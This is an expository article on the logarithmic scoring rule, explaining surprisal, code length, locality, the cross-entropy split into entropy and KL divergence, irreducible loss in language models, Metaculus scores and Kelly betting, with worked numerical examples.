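# The log score in information theory: surprisal, cross-entropy and KL divergence

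## What the log score of one forecast measures

A probability forecast assigns a probability to each possible outcome of an event, with the probabilities summing to 1. For example, a weather service might give rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 and a dry day 0.3. If the day is dry, this forecast did worse than one that gave rain 0.4, but it wasn't simply wrong, because it allowed for a dry day. To measure how much worse it did, we can use a scoring rule, which is a formula that takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a number.

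The log score, or logarithmic scoring rule, uses only f, the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred:

log score = −log₂ f

The minus sign makes the score a penalty. Its best value is zero, for a forecast that gave probability 1 to what happened, and the penalty grows without limit as f approaches zero. Some authors leave out the minus sign, so that higher is better. According to Roulston's *The Logarithmic Scoring Rule a.k.a. "ignorance"*, the statistician I. J. Good suggested the rule in 1952. Roulston and Smith named it "ignorance" in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory* (2002), where they used it to grade temperature forecasts for Heathrow airport. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the forecasting site Metaculus evaluates its users with log scores, while Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, uses the Brier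 score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome coded 0 or 1. Both rules are strictly proper: forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting what they believe.

### Surprisal and its units

Information theorists call −log₂ p the surprisal of an outcome with probability p. The log score is therefore the surprisal, in bits, of the actual outcome under the forecast.

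| Probability given to the outcome | Log score (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.001 | about 10 |

Each halving of an outcome's probability adds one bit of surprisal. Heads on a fair coin has a surprisal of one bit. *Why hydrological predictions should be evaluated using information theory* (Weijs, Schoups and van de Giesen, 2010) gives the example of a flood of the size expected once in a thousand years, which has a surprisal of about ten bits in the year it occurs.

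*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), the founding paper of information theory, was the first to use the word "bit" in print and credits it to J. W. Tukey. Logarithms to base e give "natural units", now called nats, and 1 nat is about 1.443 bits. Changing the base multiplies every score by the same constant, so it doesn't change which of two forecasts did better.

### Why a logarithm

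Shannon gave partly practical reasons for measuring information on a logarithmic scale. Adding one relay to a bank doubles the number of states the bank can take, but it raises the base-2 logarithm of that number by one, which matches how an engineer counts relays. Two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one, and the logarithm does double when the number of possible patterns is squared.

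The probabilities a forecaster gives to successive events also multiply, and logarithms turn products into sums. If a forecaster gives 1/2 to one event and 1/4 to a second, independent event, the probability of both is 1/8. The surprisal of both is 3 bits, the sum of 1 bit for the first event and 2 bits for the second. The only penalties that fall as the probability rises and add up in this way are positive multiples of −log p. Setting the penalty for probability 1/2 at one unit then fixes the base at 2.

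*In favor of logarithmic scoring* (McCutcheon, 2019) gives an example of what goes wrong without this property. Two forecasters, Ana and Ben, predict whether it will rain tomorrow in New York and in Tokyo, and both treat the cities as independent. Ana gives rain a probability of 1/2 in each city. Ben gives it 1/3 in New York and 4/5 in Tokyo. It rains in both. An evaluator can score each city separately and add the scores, or score a single forecast over the four combinations of wet and dry, in which Ana gave "rain in both" a probability of 1/4 and Ben gave it 4/15.

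| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Log score, city by city | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.585 + 0.322 = 1.907 |
| Log score, four combinations | 2 | 1.907 |
| Brier score, city by city | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Brier score, four combinations | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Lower is better in every row. For the four combinations, the Brier score sums the squared differences over all four. For the same forecasts and weather, Ben wins by the same margin under the log score whether the evaluator goes city by city or scores the combinations. Under the Brier score, Ben wins city by city but loses on the combinations.

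The events need not be independent. If the first result changes the odds of the second event, the forecaster's second probability is conditional, and the probability of both events is still the product of the two numbers. The order and wording of the questions do not matter either. Suppose the evaluator first asks Ben whether the two cities will have the same weather (2/5 on Ben's figures) and then, once Ben knows that they did, whether it rained in New York (2/3). The log scores again total 1.907 bits, but the Brier total changes from 0.48 to 0.47. McCutcheon finds a third forecaster whose Brier total lies between those two figures and who therefore beats Ben on one pair of questions and loses to Ben on the other.

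Smith and Bickel (2020), in *Additive Scoring Rules for Discrete Sample Spaces*, call a scoring rule additive when the score of a joint forecast equals a sum of scores for its marginal and conditional parts. They construct several such rules and prove that only the log score is additive in their strong sense. Additivity is useful in practice when the joint forecast is too large to write down. A knockout tournament with 64 entrants has 63 matches and 2⁶³ possible results, too many to state a probability for each. But a forecaster can give a probability for each match once its two players are known, and the 63 log scores add up to the score of the whole bracket.

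### The score as the length of a message

Roulston and Smith explain the score with two people, A and B, who hold the same forecast. A also knows what happened and must tell B in binary digits, using a code they agreed on in advance. The question is how many digits A must send.

Suppose the forecast gives dry weather a probability of 1/2, drizzle 1/4, heavy rain 1/8 and snow 1/8. A plain code for four outcomes uses two binary digits for each. A better code gives shorter code words to more likely outcomes: 0 for dry, 10 for drizzle, 110 for heavy rain and 111 for snow. No code word is the beginning of another, so B always knows where a message ends. The lengths are 1, 2, 3 and 3 digits, which equal the surprisals of the four outcomes in bits. If it snows, A sends three digits and the log score of the forecast is 3 bits. This is the amount of information B still lacked after reading the forecast,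 which is why the score is called "ignorance".

The probabilities in this example are all powers of one half, which is why the lengths come out whole. An outcome with probability 0.1 has a surprisal of 3.32 bits, and nobody can send 0.32 of a digit. Shannon's construction deals with the general case. List the messages from most to least probable, give each the total probability of those above it in the list, and write that total as a binary fraction cut off after m places, where m is the whole number satisfying

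log₂(1/p) ≤ m < 1 + log₂(1/p)

This recipe produces the weather code above. Each message is less than one binary digit longer than its surprisal. For a single forecast, that excess can be large relative to the surprisal. For example, an outcome with probability 0.9 has a surprisal of 0.15 bits but still takes a whole digit to report.

The gap per forecast shrinks over long sequences, because the excess of less than one digit applies to the whole message, however long. A hundred independent forecasts of 0.9 that all come true have log scores totalling 15.2 bits. A needs 100 digits to report the outcomes one by one, but only 16 to send the full record as one message. With N forecasts, the excess per forecast is below 1/N of a digit. So −log₂ f is an exact length only in special cases, and otherwise it is the length per forecast that good codes approach. This is enough for Roulston and Smith,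 who consider the details of the code unimportant and take its existence as a "philosophical basis" for the score.

### Only the outcome that happened counts

The length of A's message depends only on the code word for what happened. So the log score does not depend on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability among the other outcomes, a property called locality. With two outcomes every scoring rule is local, because the probability of one fixes the probability of the other. With three or more, the log score is the only strictly proper rule that is local, up to a constant multiple. Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and H. Edward Massengill proved this in 1966 for smooth rules, and McCutcheon later removed the smoothness condition.

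This is the idea of the 1966 proof. Let s(x) be the penalty when the outcome that happened had forecast probability x, and let three outcomes have true probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. For the honest forecast to have the lowest expected penalty, moving a small amount of forecast probability from the first outcome to the second must leave the expected penalty unchanged to first order, so p₁s′(p₁) = p₂s′(p₂). Since this must hold for any p₁ and p₂, x·s′(x) is constant, and s(x) must be a multiple of −log x. With only two outcomes, p₂ must equal 1 − p₁, so the condition is much weaker and the Brier score satisfies it too.

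Many people object to locality when the outcomes have an order. If a river's flow is measured at 210 cubic metres per second, a forecast of 200 was good by ordinary standards, and surely better than one of 400. Some scores, such as the continuous ranked probability score, take nearness into account. This score compares the forecast's cumulative distribution with the observed value over the whole range, so it penalises probability placed far from the observation more than probability placed close to it. Weijs and colleagues show an example in which one flow forecast gets a better value of this score than another (9.59 against 12.24, lower being better) although it gave less probability to the flow that occurred.

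Their reply to the objection is that a hydrologist who thinks 210 quite possible should say so in the forecast, by giving the range around 210 a probability of, say, 0.2, and will then score only 2.3 bits if the flow lands there. On this view, the forecaster should account for nearness in the forecast, and an evaluator who gives credit for it afterwards adds information that neither the forecast nor the observation contained. Weijs and colleagues make this argument most strongly about scores used to fit models, where a non-local score makes the model learn from the probabilities it gave to events that nobody observed. They call that a "violation of scientific logic". They also concede that the usefulness of a forecast often depends on distance, since a reservoir operator who prepares for 200 is nearly ready for 210, but usefulness to a particular person is a different quantity from information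 about the river.

The first part is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks the log score can't give credit for near misses, but the charge of bad logic seems too strong. *A categorical characterization of relative entropy on standard Borel spaces* (2017) lists the ranked probability score, which applies to ordered categories, among the strictly proper rules, so a forecaster graded on it has no reason to misreport. An evaluator who cares about distance can use such a score openly and coherently, as long as nobody interprets the result in bits.

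### Forecasts of zero

A forecast of exactly 200, taken literally, gives probability zero to 210. If the outcome is 210, the log score is infinite, and the average stays infinite even if every later forecast is perfect. The score is infinite because an optimal code has no codeword for an outcome that the forecast ruled out, so A cannot report 210 with a message of any length.

Roulston and Smith regard this as a fault in the forecast. They cite Cromwell's rule, the statistician Dennis Lindley's warning against giving probability zero to anything that is not truly impossible, and they point out how easily zeros arise by accident. Weather centres run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and use the share of runs with each outcome as its probability. An outcome that appears in none of the runs gets a zero, although the runs are few and the model is imperfect. Their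 remedy is to add one fictitious run, or ensemble member, and to divide it equally among the outcomes. With N real runs, n outcomes and Qᵢ runs that show outcome i, the forecast becomes

fᵢ = (Qᵢ + 1/n) / (N + 1)

If all 50 runs put tomorrow's temperature above the seasonal average, then "below average" receives a probability of 0.5/51, or about 0.01, and the forecast scores 6.7 bits if it happens. A probability of zero would have made that score infinite. If the temperature is above average, the forecast scores 0.014 bits instead of the zero it would have scored by ruling out "below average".

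A cruder way to limit the penalty is to set a minimum probability. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) describes experiments with a minimum of 10⁻⁴ for any individual's probability and 10⁻⁸ for a combined forecast, which caps the penalties at about 13 and 27 bits. The fictitious member has the advantage that its cap depends on how much evidence the forecaster had rather than on someone's choice, since more runs justify a smaller minimum.

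Neither device addresses a related objection by the economist Reinhard Selten, who argued in 1998 that the log score is too sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities, which theory can seldom determine precisely. If the event occurs, a forecast of 10⁻⁵ scores 17 bits and one of 10⁻¹⁰ scores 33. McCutcheon replies that such events are so rare that the error hardly matters on average. Indeed, if the true probability is 10⁻⁵, stating 10⁻¹⁰ raises the expected score by less than 0.0002 bits per forecast. But evaluators compare finite records, and one such event can decide the ranking in a record of a few hundred forecasts, so Selten's objection still holds there.

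### Counting information

McCutcheon argues that the log score should be the clear favourite among scoring rules, and perhaps the only serious contender. The argument starts with a game of twenty questions in which someone thinks of a number from 1 to 1024. Either answer to "Is it greater than 512?" rules out half the numbers, so the probability of the true number doubles and the player gains one bit. The player can find the number with ten such questions. The gain from "Is it greater than 256?" depends on the answer. A "no" multiplies the probability of the true number by four and gives 2 bits, while a "yes", which is three times as likely, multiplies it by 4/3 and gives 0.415 bits. The average gain is 0.811 bits, which is less than the one bit from the even split, so the even split is the better question.

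The same calculation applies to a weather forecaster. When it rains, the probability of rain rises to 1, so a forecaster who gave it a probability of 1/4 learns 2 bits, and one who gave it 1/2 learns 1 bit. In general, a forecaster who gave the outcome a probability of f learns −log₂ f bits when it occurs. On this account, a good forecaster has as little as possible left to learn from the outcome.

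This is hard to fault as a description of what the log score measures, but as an argument for preferring the log score, it assumes most of what it needs to show. A player of twenty questions wants each answer to carry as many bits as possible, while a forecaster wants the outcome to carry as few as possible. The logarithm measures the bits in both cases, so the preference for a low score comes from the forecaster's aim, and someone with a different aim may want a different measure. For this reason, *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) treats the choice of rule as a value judgment. If the event happens, forecasts of 0.01 and 0.001 differ by 3.3 bits under the log score but by only 0.018 under the Brier score, and no fact about probability determines how far apart their scores should be.

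McCutcheon calls these considerations heuristic and then gives an argument that does not start from bits. Someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7, but if the die is rolled, Amy gives a six 1/3 and Beatrice gives it 1/2. The coin lands heads. Over the three outcomes (heads, tails with a six, tails without), Amy's Brier score is 0.14 and Beatrice's is 0.135, so Amy does worse because of her opinion about a die that was not rolled. Their log scores are equal, at 0.51 bits. If a penalty should reflect only the opinions that the outcome tested, then the score must be local, and by the 1966 theorem it must be the log score.

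This argument is better, since nearness cannot justify the difference between Amy and Beatrice and the premise is not about information. A defender of the Brier score can still reject the premise. The Brier score remains strictly proper, so neither woman has a reason to misstate her beliefs, and over many tosses the die will be rolled often enough to test them both. The example does show that anyone who wants to grade a forecast solely on the evidence of the outcome that occurred has only one strictly proper rule to use.

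## How the expected score splits into entropy and KL divergence

A single log score depends partly on luck. A forecaster who had good reason to give rain a probability of 0.1 still scores 3.3 bits if it rains. The expected score removes the luck by averaging over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It has two parts, one due to the unpredictability of the event and one due to the error in the forecast.

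### The derivation

Suppose an event has n possible outcomes with true probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and a forecast gives them f₁, …, fₙ. For now, take the true probabilities as given. Outcome i occurs with probability pᵢ and then costs −log₂ fᵢ bits, so the expected log score, or cross-entropy, is

H(p, f) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ fᵢ

Subtracting and adding Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ changes nothing, but it lets us regroup the terms:

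H(p, f) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ + Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ − Σ pᵢ log₂ fᵢ

H(p, f) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ + Σ pᵢ log₂ (pᵢ/fᵢ)

H(p, f) = H(p) + D(p‖f)

The first term, H(p), is the entropy, the average surprisal for a forecaster who states the true probabilities. The second, D(p‖f), is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra surprisal, in bits, from stating f instead. Outcomes with pᵢ = 0 add nothing to either sum. If the forecast assigns zero probability to an outcome that can happen, the divergence is infinite.

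The divergence is never negative. To prove this, we need only the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Put x = fᵢ/pᵢ and sum over the outcomes that can happen:

−D(p‖f) · ln 2 = Σ pᵢ ln(fᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢ(fᵢ/pᵢ − 1) = Σ fᵢ − 1 ≤ 0

The last step holds because the forecast probabilities of these outcomes sum to at most 1. The divergence is zero only if both inequalities are equalities. Equality in the first requires fᵢ = pᵢ for every outcome that can happen. These probabilities sum to 1, so the forecast gives every other outcome probability zero. So D(p‖f) is zero only when f = p.

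This split implies that the log score is strictly proper. Suppose a forecaster believes f and announces g. The forecaster then expects a score of H(f, g) = H(f) + D(f‖g). The announcement doesn't affect H(f), and the divergence is zero only if g = f, so the forecaster gets the best expected score only by announcing f.

Other proper scores split in the same way. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a score's entropy as the expected penalty for forecasting the true distribution, and its divergence as the extra expected penalty for making another forecast. For the Brier score of a yes-or-no event with true probability p and forecast probability f, the entropy is p(1 − p) and the divergence is (f − p)².

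### Where the Brier score disagrees

These two divergences can rank the same forecasts in opposite orders. Roulston and Smith give an example in which an event has a true probability of 0.25, one model forecasts 0.05 and another forecasts 0.475. If the event is rain, the scores are as follows.

| | Forecast 0.05 | Forecast 0.475 |
|---|---|---|
| Log score if it rains (bits) | 4.322 | 1.074 |
| Log score if it is dry (bits) | 0.074 | 0.930 |
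| Expected log score (bits) | 1.136 | 0.966 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.811 | 0.811 |
| KL divergence (bits) | 0.325 | 0.154 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.2275 | 0.2381 |

The forecast of 0.475 has the better expected log score, but 0.05 has the better expected Brier score. The Brier comparison depends only on the size of the error, which is 0.2 for the forecast of 0.05 and 0.225 for the forecast of 0.475. Squaring each error and adding 0.1875, the value of p(1 − p), gives the last row of the table.

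Under the log score, the direction of the error matters too. The forecast of 0.05 does 0.86 bits better on each dry day and 3.25 bits worse on each rainy one. Dry days are three times as common, but the loss on a rainy day is nearly four times the gain on a dry one, so the forecast does worse on average. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proves the general result for two outcomes. If two forecasts miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions, the less confident one, which has the higher entropy, gets the better expected log score. If the true probability is exactly 0.5, their expected scores are equal.

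Machete also shows that a cautious forecast can have a somewhat larger error than an overconfident one and still do as well under the log score. In this example, forecasts of 0.475 and about 0.092 have the same expected log score. Any forecast between 0.025 and 0.092 therefore beats 0.475 under the Brier score but loses to it under the log score.

More data would not settle the disagreement, since these are already expected values. Strict propriety guarantees only that the true probability, 0.25, has a better expected score than any other forecast under both rules. As Waghmare and Ziegel note, different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. Which ranking to prefer depends on the application, and someone who would suffer badly from unexpected rain has a reason to prefer the log score's ranking here.

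### Why the direction of the divergence matters

Although people often describe the KL divergence as a distance, it generally changes when we swap its two arguments. For the forecast of 0.05, D(p‖f) is 0.325 bits, while

D(f‖p) = 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.25) + 0.95 log₂(0.95/0.75) = 0.208 bits

The log score uses D(p‖f) because outcomes occur with their true probabilities. The reverse, D(f‖p), averages over the forecaster's beliefs instead. It is the number of bits that someone who believes the probability is 0.05 would expect to lose by announcing 0.25.

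The two divergences differ most when a forecast neglects a possible outcome. If the forecaster lowers the probability of rain from 0.05 towards zero, D(p‖f) grows without limit, because it still rains on a quarter of days. D(f‖p) never rises above 0.415 bits, because its average gives rain almost no weight. The opposite mistake is to give rain a probability of 0.25 in a place where it never rains. The expected penalty under the log score is then only 0.415 bits, although D(f‖p) is infinite. The log score therefore penalizes forecasters only modestly for giving probability to things that do not happen, but without limit for neglecting things that do.

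### The score that forecasters expect

Forecasters who believe their own forecast f expect to score H(f), the entropy of the forecast. Their actual average score is H(p, f). In the rain example, the forecaster who gives 0.05 expects 0.286 bits but averages 1.136. The one who gives 0.475 expects 0.998 bits and averages 0.966, which is slightly better than expected even though the forecast is far from the truth. The gap between expected and actual scores therefore differs from the KL divergence.

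Roulston and Smith note that, over many forecasts, the average score should match the average entropy of the forecasts. They warn that forecasters who always state the base rate also pass this test, so passing is not in itself a sign of skill. Where it rains on a quarter of days, someone who gives rain a probability of 0.25 every day expects an average score of 0.811 bits and gets it. A forecaster can pass even with the wrong probabilities, because someone who says 0.5 every day expects one bit and scores one bit in any climate.

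Suppose that a barometer reading divides the days into two equally common kinds, with rain on 5% of the first kind and 45% of the second. A forecaster who reads the barometer and states 0.05 on the first kind of day and 0.45 on the second expects an average score of 0.640 bits, which matches the actual average. This forecaster and the one who always says 0.25 both pass the test, but the barometer reader does better by about 0.17 bits a day.

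### What the true distribution is

The barometer also makes it less clear what p is. On a day of the first kind, is the true probability of rain 0.05 or 0.25? A weather service can at least count similar days, but many forecasts concern events that happen only once. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) takes an example from an interview with Barack Obama about the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden. Obama said that the evidence beforehand had made it a "55/45 situation" whether bin Laden was in the compound. Bin Laden was either there or not, so it is unclear what the true probability could be.

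One answer is a long-run frequency, the value that the share of successes approaches as people repeat a trial indefinitely under identical conditions. Dawid points out that nobody ever observes this limit, so its existence is an assumption, though a well-supported one for coin tosses. A single event may have no natural sequence of trials. Some people imagine rerunning the history of the world and counting outcomes across the reruns, which Dawid finds "closer to science fiction than to real science". An event may also belong to several sequences with different frequencies. The same day belongs to the sequence of all days, with a frequency of 0.25, and to the sequence of days with that barometer reading, with a frequency of 0.05.

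A second answer defines the true distribution relative to a stated body of information. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, call a forecast ideal if it equals the conditional distribution of the outcome given that information. Both 0.25 and 0.05 are then correct, the first given only the climate and the second given the barometer as well. Holzmann and Eulert prove that an ideal forecast based on more information has a lower expected score under any strictly proper rule, unless the extra information never changes the forecast. The extra information lowers the entropy term in the split, here from 0.811 to 0.640 bits.

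This result compares averages, so the better-informed forecaster can still score worse on a given day. On a dry day of the second kind, the forecast of 0.45 for rain scores 0.86 bits, while the base-rate forecast scores 0.42. The result also assumes, as *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) explains, that both forecasters make optimal use of what they know, since a forecaster who misreads the barometer may do worse than one who has no barometer.

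The third candidate for p is another person's belief. An analyst who was 80% sure that bin Laden was there would expect a forecast of 0.55 to score 0.920 bits, of which 0.722 is entropy and 0.198 is divergence. Someone who agreed with the forecast would expect 0.993 bits, all of it entropy. Someone who already knew that he was there would expect 0.862 bits, all of it divergence. The forecast did score 0.862 bits. Everyone who knows the outcome must agree on that number, but they can disagree about how much of it to blame on the forecaster.

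The information reading suits the log score best of the three. It applies to single events, and it explains why better instruments can make the weather more predictable without changing the weather. Roulston and Smith implicitly use this reading. Their true distribution starts from the atmospheric states consistent with the observations, allowing for instrument error, and evolves them under the real dynamics. More accurate instruments would therefore give a different p. The drawback is that an entropy means little until we specify what information p is based on. Dawid concludes that even when the information is fixed, the resulting probabilities are typically impossible to compute.

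### Why the split cannot be observed

An evaluator can calculate an average log score from forecasts and outcomes, but cannot tell from these alone how much of it is entropy. An average of 0.966 bits could come from the forecast of 0.475 for an event with a true probability of 0.25, or from a perfect forecast for an event with a true probability of about 0.39. If the same situation recurs often enough, the evaluator can estimate p from the event's observed frequency and so distinguish the two cases. When every forecast concerns a different situation, the evaluator has only one outcome from each unknown distribution and cannot estimate p this way.

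For this reason, Roulston and Smith conclude that there is no way to know when a model has become perfect. The evaluator can still estimate an upper limit on the entropy. Because the divergence cannot be negative, the entropy is at most the expected score of any forecaster with the same information, and the best average score over a long record gives an estimate of that limit.

### Irreducible loss in language models

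Language models provide a large-scale example. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) based on the preceding text, called the context. Its training loss is the average log score of the tokens that actually came next, usually in nats. Applying the split to each context and averaging gives

loss = average entropy of the next token given the context + average KL divergence

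Researchers call the first term the irreducible loss because training cannot lower it, but it is fixed only for a given context. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) attributes it to relevant information missing from the input, so supplying that information lowers the loss, as the barometer did.

Estimating the entropy from counts would require many occurrences of each context, and the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models on more and more text and treated their losses as increasingly tight upper bounds on the entropy. They estimate that each doubling of the context length shrinks the gap between the entropy and its long-context limit by about 20% in a collection of short stories and 17%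 in Wikipedia articles.

Another approach is to extrapolate. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) fitted curves to the losses of models trained with increasing amounts of computation. The fitted curves level off at a constant, which the paper interprets as the entropy of the data. It interprets the rest of the loss as the KL divergence. This interpretation depends on the curves keeping their shape far beyond the models anyone has trained.

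*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, November 2026) shows how much depends on that assumption. The researchers extrapolated from public models' losses to estimate a floor of 0.593 bits per byte of text, for contexts of up to 512 bytes. Under the same conditions, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base achieved 0.638 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base achieved 0.682. Because the true floor is unknown, they repeated their analysis with the floor set to Kimi's loss, the highest value these results allow.

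For a separate sample of recent web pages, with longer contexts, they fitted the losses of five model families and kept every floor that fitted nearly as well as the best one. The best-fitting floor was 0.458 bits per byte, and the floors they kept ranged from 0.375 to 0.508. DeepSeek's model had already achieved a loss of 0.481 on these pages, so the floor could not be higher than that, and they cut the range off there. Kimi's loss was 0.491. The table shows the two models' losses minus each assumed floor.

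| Text | Assumed floor | Inferred divergence, Kimi | Inferred divergence, DeepSeek | DeepSeek minus Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts up to 512 bytes | 0.593 | 0.044 | 0.089 | 0.044 |
| Contexts up to 512 bytes | 0.638 | 0 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Recent web pages | 0.375 | 0.115 | 0.106 | −0.009 |
| Recent web pages | 0.458 | 0.033 | 0.024 | −0.009 |
| Recent web pages | 0.481 | 0.009 | 0 | −0.009 |

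On the recent pages, the divergence inferred for DeepSeek's model could be anywhere from zero to 0.106 bits per byte, so the same loss could come from a perfect model or from one that could still improve substantially. For each text, the difference between the two models' divergences doesn't depend on the assumed entropy floor, because both losses contain the same entropy and subtraction removes it. The models' ranking changes between the two settings because their measured losses change order, regardless of the floor.

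Comparing a model's loss with the entropy of its own predictions does not show where the floor is either. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a model that ignores the context and always assigns each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. Its loss equals the average entropy of its predictions, as with the forecaster who always states the base rate, yet it misses all the information that the context could have provided.

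Some common ways of describing progress therefore depend on the floor as well as the losses. With a floor of 0.593, DeepSeek's model is twice as far from perfect prediction as Kimi's in the first setting. With a floor of 0.55, it would be only one and a half times as far. Kimi's loss is 0.044 bits per byte lower than DeepSeek's whichever floor is used.

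## Reading differences between log scores as bits

Kimi's lead of 0.044 bits per byte has a direct interpretation. Suppose that two forecasters gave the outcome that occurred probabilities f and g. The second forecaster's log score minus the first's is

−log₂ g − (−log₂ f) = log₂(f/g)

A lead of one bit therefore means that the first forecaster gave the outcome twice the probability, and a lead of three bits means eight times. A lead of 0.044 bits per byte is a factor of 1.03, so Kimi's model gave the bytes of the actual text about 3% more probability than DeepSeek's did, on geometric average. Leads add up, so over 1,000 bytes this one comes to 44 bits, a factor of about 18 trillion in the probability of the whole text.

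Statisticians call f/g a likelihood ratio, and it measures how strongly an outcome favours one forecast over the other. Suppose an evaluator is sure that one of two forecasters is stating the right probabilities, and initially gives each an equal chance of being that one. Once one forecaster leads by 10 bits, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in that forecaster's favour.

The expected lead is the difference between the two forecasters' KL divergences, because the entropy cancels, as it did for the language models:

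H(p, g) − H(p, f) = D(p‖g) − D(p‖f)

### Continuous quantities

Any exact value of a continuous quantity, such as temperature or a river's flow, has probability zero, so forecasters state a probability density, which is a probability per unit of measurement. The log score is then −log₂ of the density at the observed value, so it depends on the unit. Weijs and colleagues report log scores of 4.18 for forecast A and 3.92 for forecast B, the two flow forecasts that the continuous ranked probability score and the log score rank in opposite orders. These scores match the densities in their graph if the scores are in nats. The table converts them to bits and then changes the unit of flow.

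| Unit of flow | Forecast A (bits) | Forecast B (bits) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic metres per second | 6.030 | 5.655 | 0.375 |
| Litres per second | 15.996 | 15.621 | 0.375 |
| Thousands of cubic metres per second | −3.935 | −4.310 | 0.375 |

The scores in the last row are negative because the densities were above 1 in that unit, not because the forecasts were better than perfect. In every unit, B's density at the observed flow was 1.3 times A's.

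Roulston and Smith calculate how much worse a mistaken forecast scores on average than the true distribution when both are normal (bell-shaped). If the forecast's centre is off by b and the true variance is σ², the forecast scores best on average by stating a variance of σ² + b². Suppose the true standard deviation is 2°C and the forecast's centre is 2°C too high. A forecast with a standard deviation of 2°C then scores 0.72 bits worse on average than the true distribution, while one with 2.83°C scores only 0.50 bits worse. Both figures would be the same in Fahrenheit because they are differences between log scores.

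### Metaculus points in bits

Metaculus rescales log scores so that higher is better. According to the formulas in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, its Baseline score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × (1 − L), where L is the log score in bits. A forecast of 50% gets zero and a perfect forecast gets 100, so 100 points are one bit. For a question with more options, a forecast that gives them all equal probability gets zero and a perfect forecast still gets 100. With eight options, 100 points are therefore three bits.

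The Peer score compares a user's log score with the average of everyone else's on the same question. It takes the difference in nats and multiplies it by 100.

| Metaculus score | Points per bit |
|---|---|
| Baseline, yes-or-no question | 100 |
| Baseline, eight options | 33.3 |
| Baseline, continuous question | 34.7 |
| Peer | 69.3 |

A gain of 20 Baseline points is therefore 0.2 bits on a yes-or-no question but 0.6 bits on an eight-option one. Subtracting one user's Peer score from another's overstates the gap between their log scores, because each user's log score counts in the other's average. With n forecasters, the difference is too large by a factor of n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two forecasters and close to 1 for a large crowd.

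These conversions apply to a forecast at one moment. Metaculus averages scores over the time a question is open and counts a user's score as zero until their first forecast. It also limits yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst Baseline score is −897, which corresponds to a log score of 9.97 bits.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a user who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening. The added last column shows the KL divergence from this belief to each possible forecast.

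| Forecast | Score if yes | Score if no | Expected score | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +48 | −74 | +24 | 0.037 |
| 80% | +68 | −132 | +28 | 0 |
| 90% | +85 | −232 | +21 | 0.064 |
| 99% | +99 | −564 | −34 | 0.618 |

The entropy of an 80% chance is 0.722 bits, so the honest forecast has an expected score of 100 × (1 − 0.722) = 27.8, which rounds to +28. Reporting 90% instead lowers the expected score by 6.4 points, which is 100 times the KL divergence in bits. Reporting 99% lowers it by 62 points, more than twice the honest forecast's expected score, so the user does worse on average than someone who says 50%.

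The same arithmetic gives the monetary value of evidence. A LessWrong post, *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, considers a forecaster who receives b units of money for each bit of improvement in the log score. Before seeing a new clue, the forecaster expects it to be worth b times the mutual information between the clue and the outcome, which is the average drop in entropy from seeing the clue. The barometer in the rain example lowers the entropy from 0.811 to 0.640 bits, so reading it is worth 0.17b a day, or 17 Baseline points. Someone who pays forecasters this way can set b higher for questions that deserve more effort.

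### What a bit is worth to a gambler

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) gave bits a value in money. He imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire while bookmakers are still taking bets at even odds. If the wire is always right, the gambler stakes everything each time, and the capital doubles with every game.

If the wire is right only 80% of the time, betting everything still gives the highest expected capital, which grows by a factor of 1.6 per game. But that average comes from the few gamblers who never lose and become extremely rich. The chance of having any money left after 20 games is about 1%, and a gambler who keeps betting everything is certain to go broke eventually. Kelly therefore maximised the long-run growth rate, which is the average logarithm of the factor by which each bet multiplies the capital. When the bookmaker takes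 no cut, the gambler achieves this by dividing the whole capital among the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, whatever the odds.

Suppose a bookmaker sets odds from a forecast g, paying 1/g for each dollar on the outcome that occurs. A gambler who divides all their capital among the outcomes, with a fraction f on the one that occurs, ends up with f/g times the earlier capital. This factor is 2 to the power of the gambler's log-score lead over the bookmaker in bits, so after many bets the capital has grown by 2 to the power of the total lead. At even odds on a yes-or-no question, the Baseline score gives the same factor, with +68 points multiplying the capital by 1.6 and −132 points multiplying it by 0.4. If the true chance of an outcome is 80%, a gambler who stakes 80% of their capital on it gains 0.278 bits per bet on average, a growth rate of 21%. Staking 99% on it gives a growth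 rate of −21% per bet, even though the gambler favours the more likely outcome.

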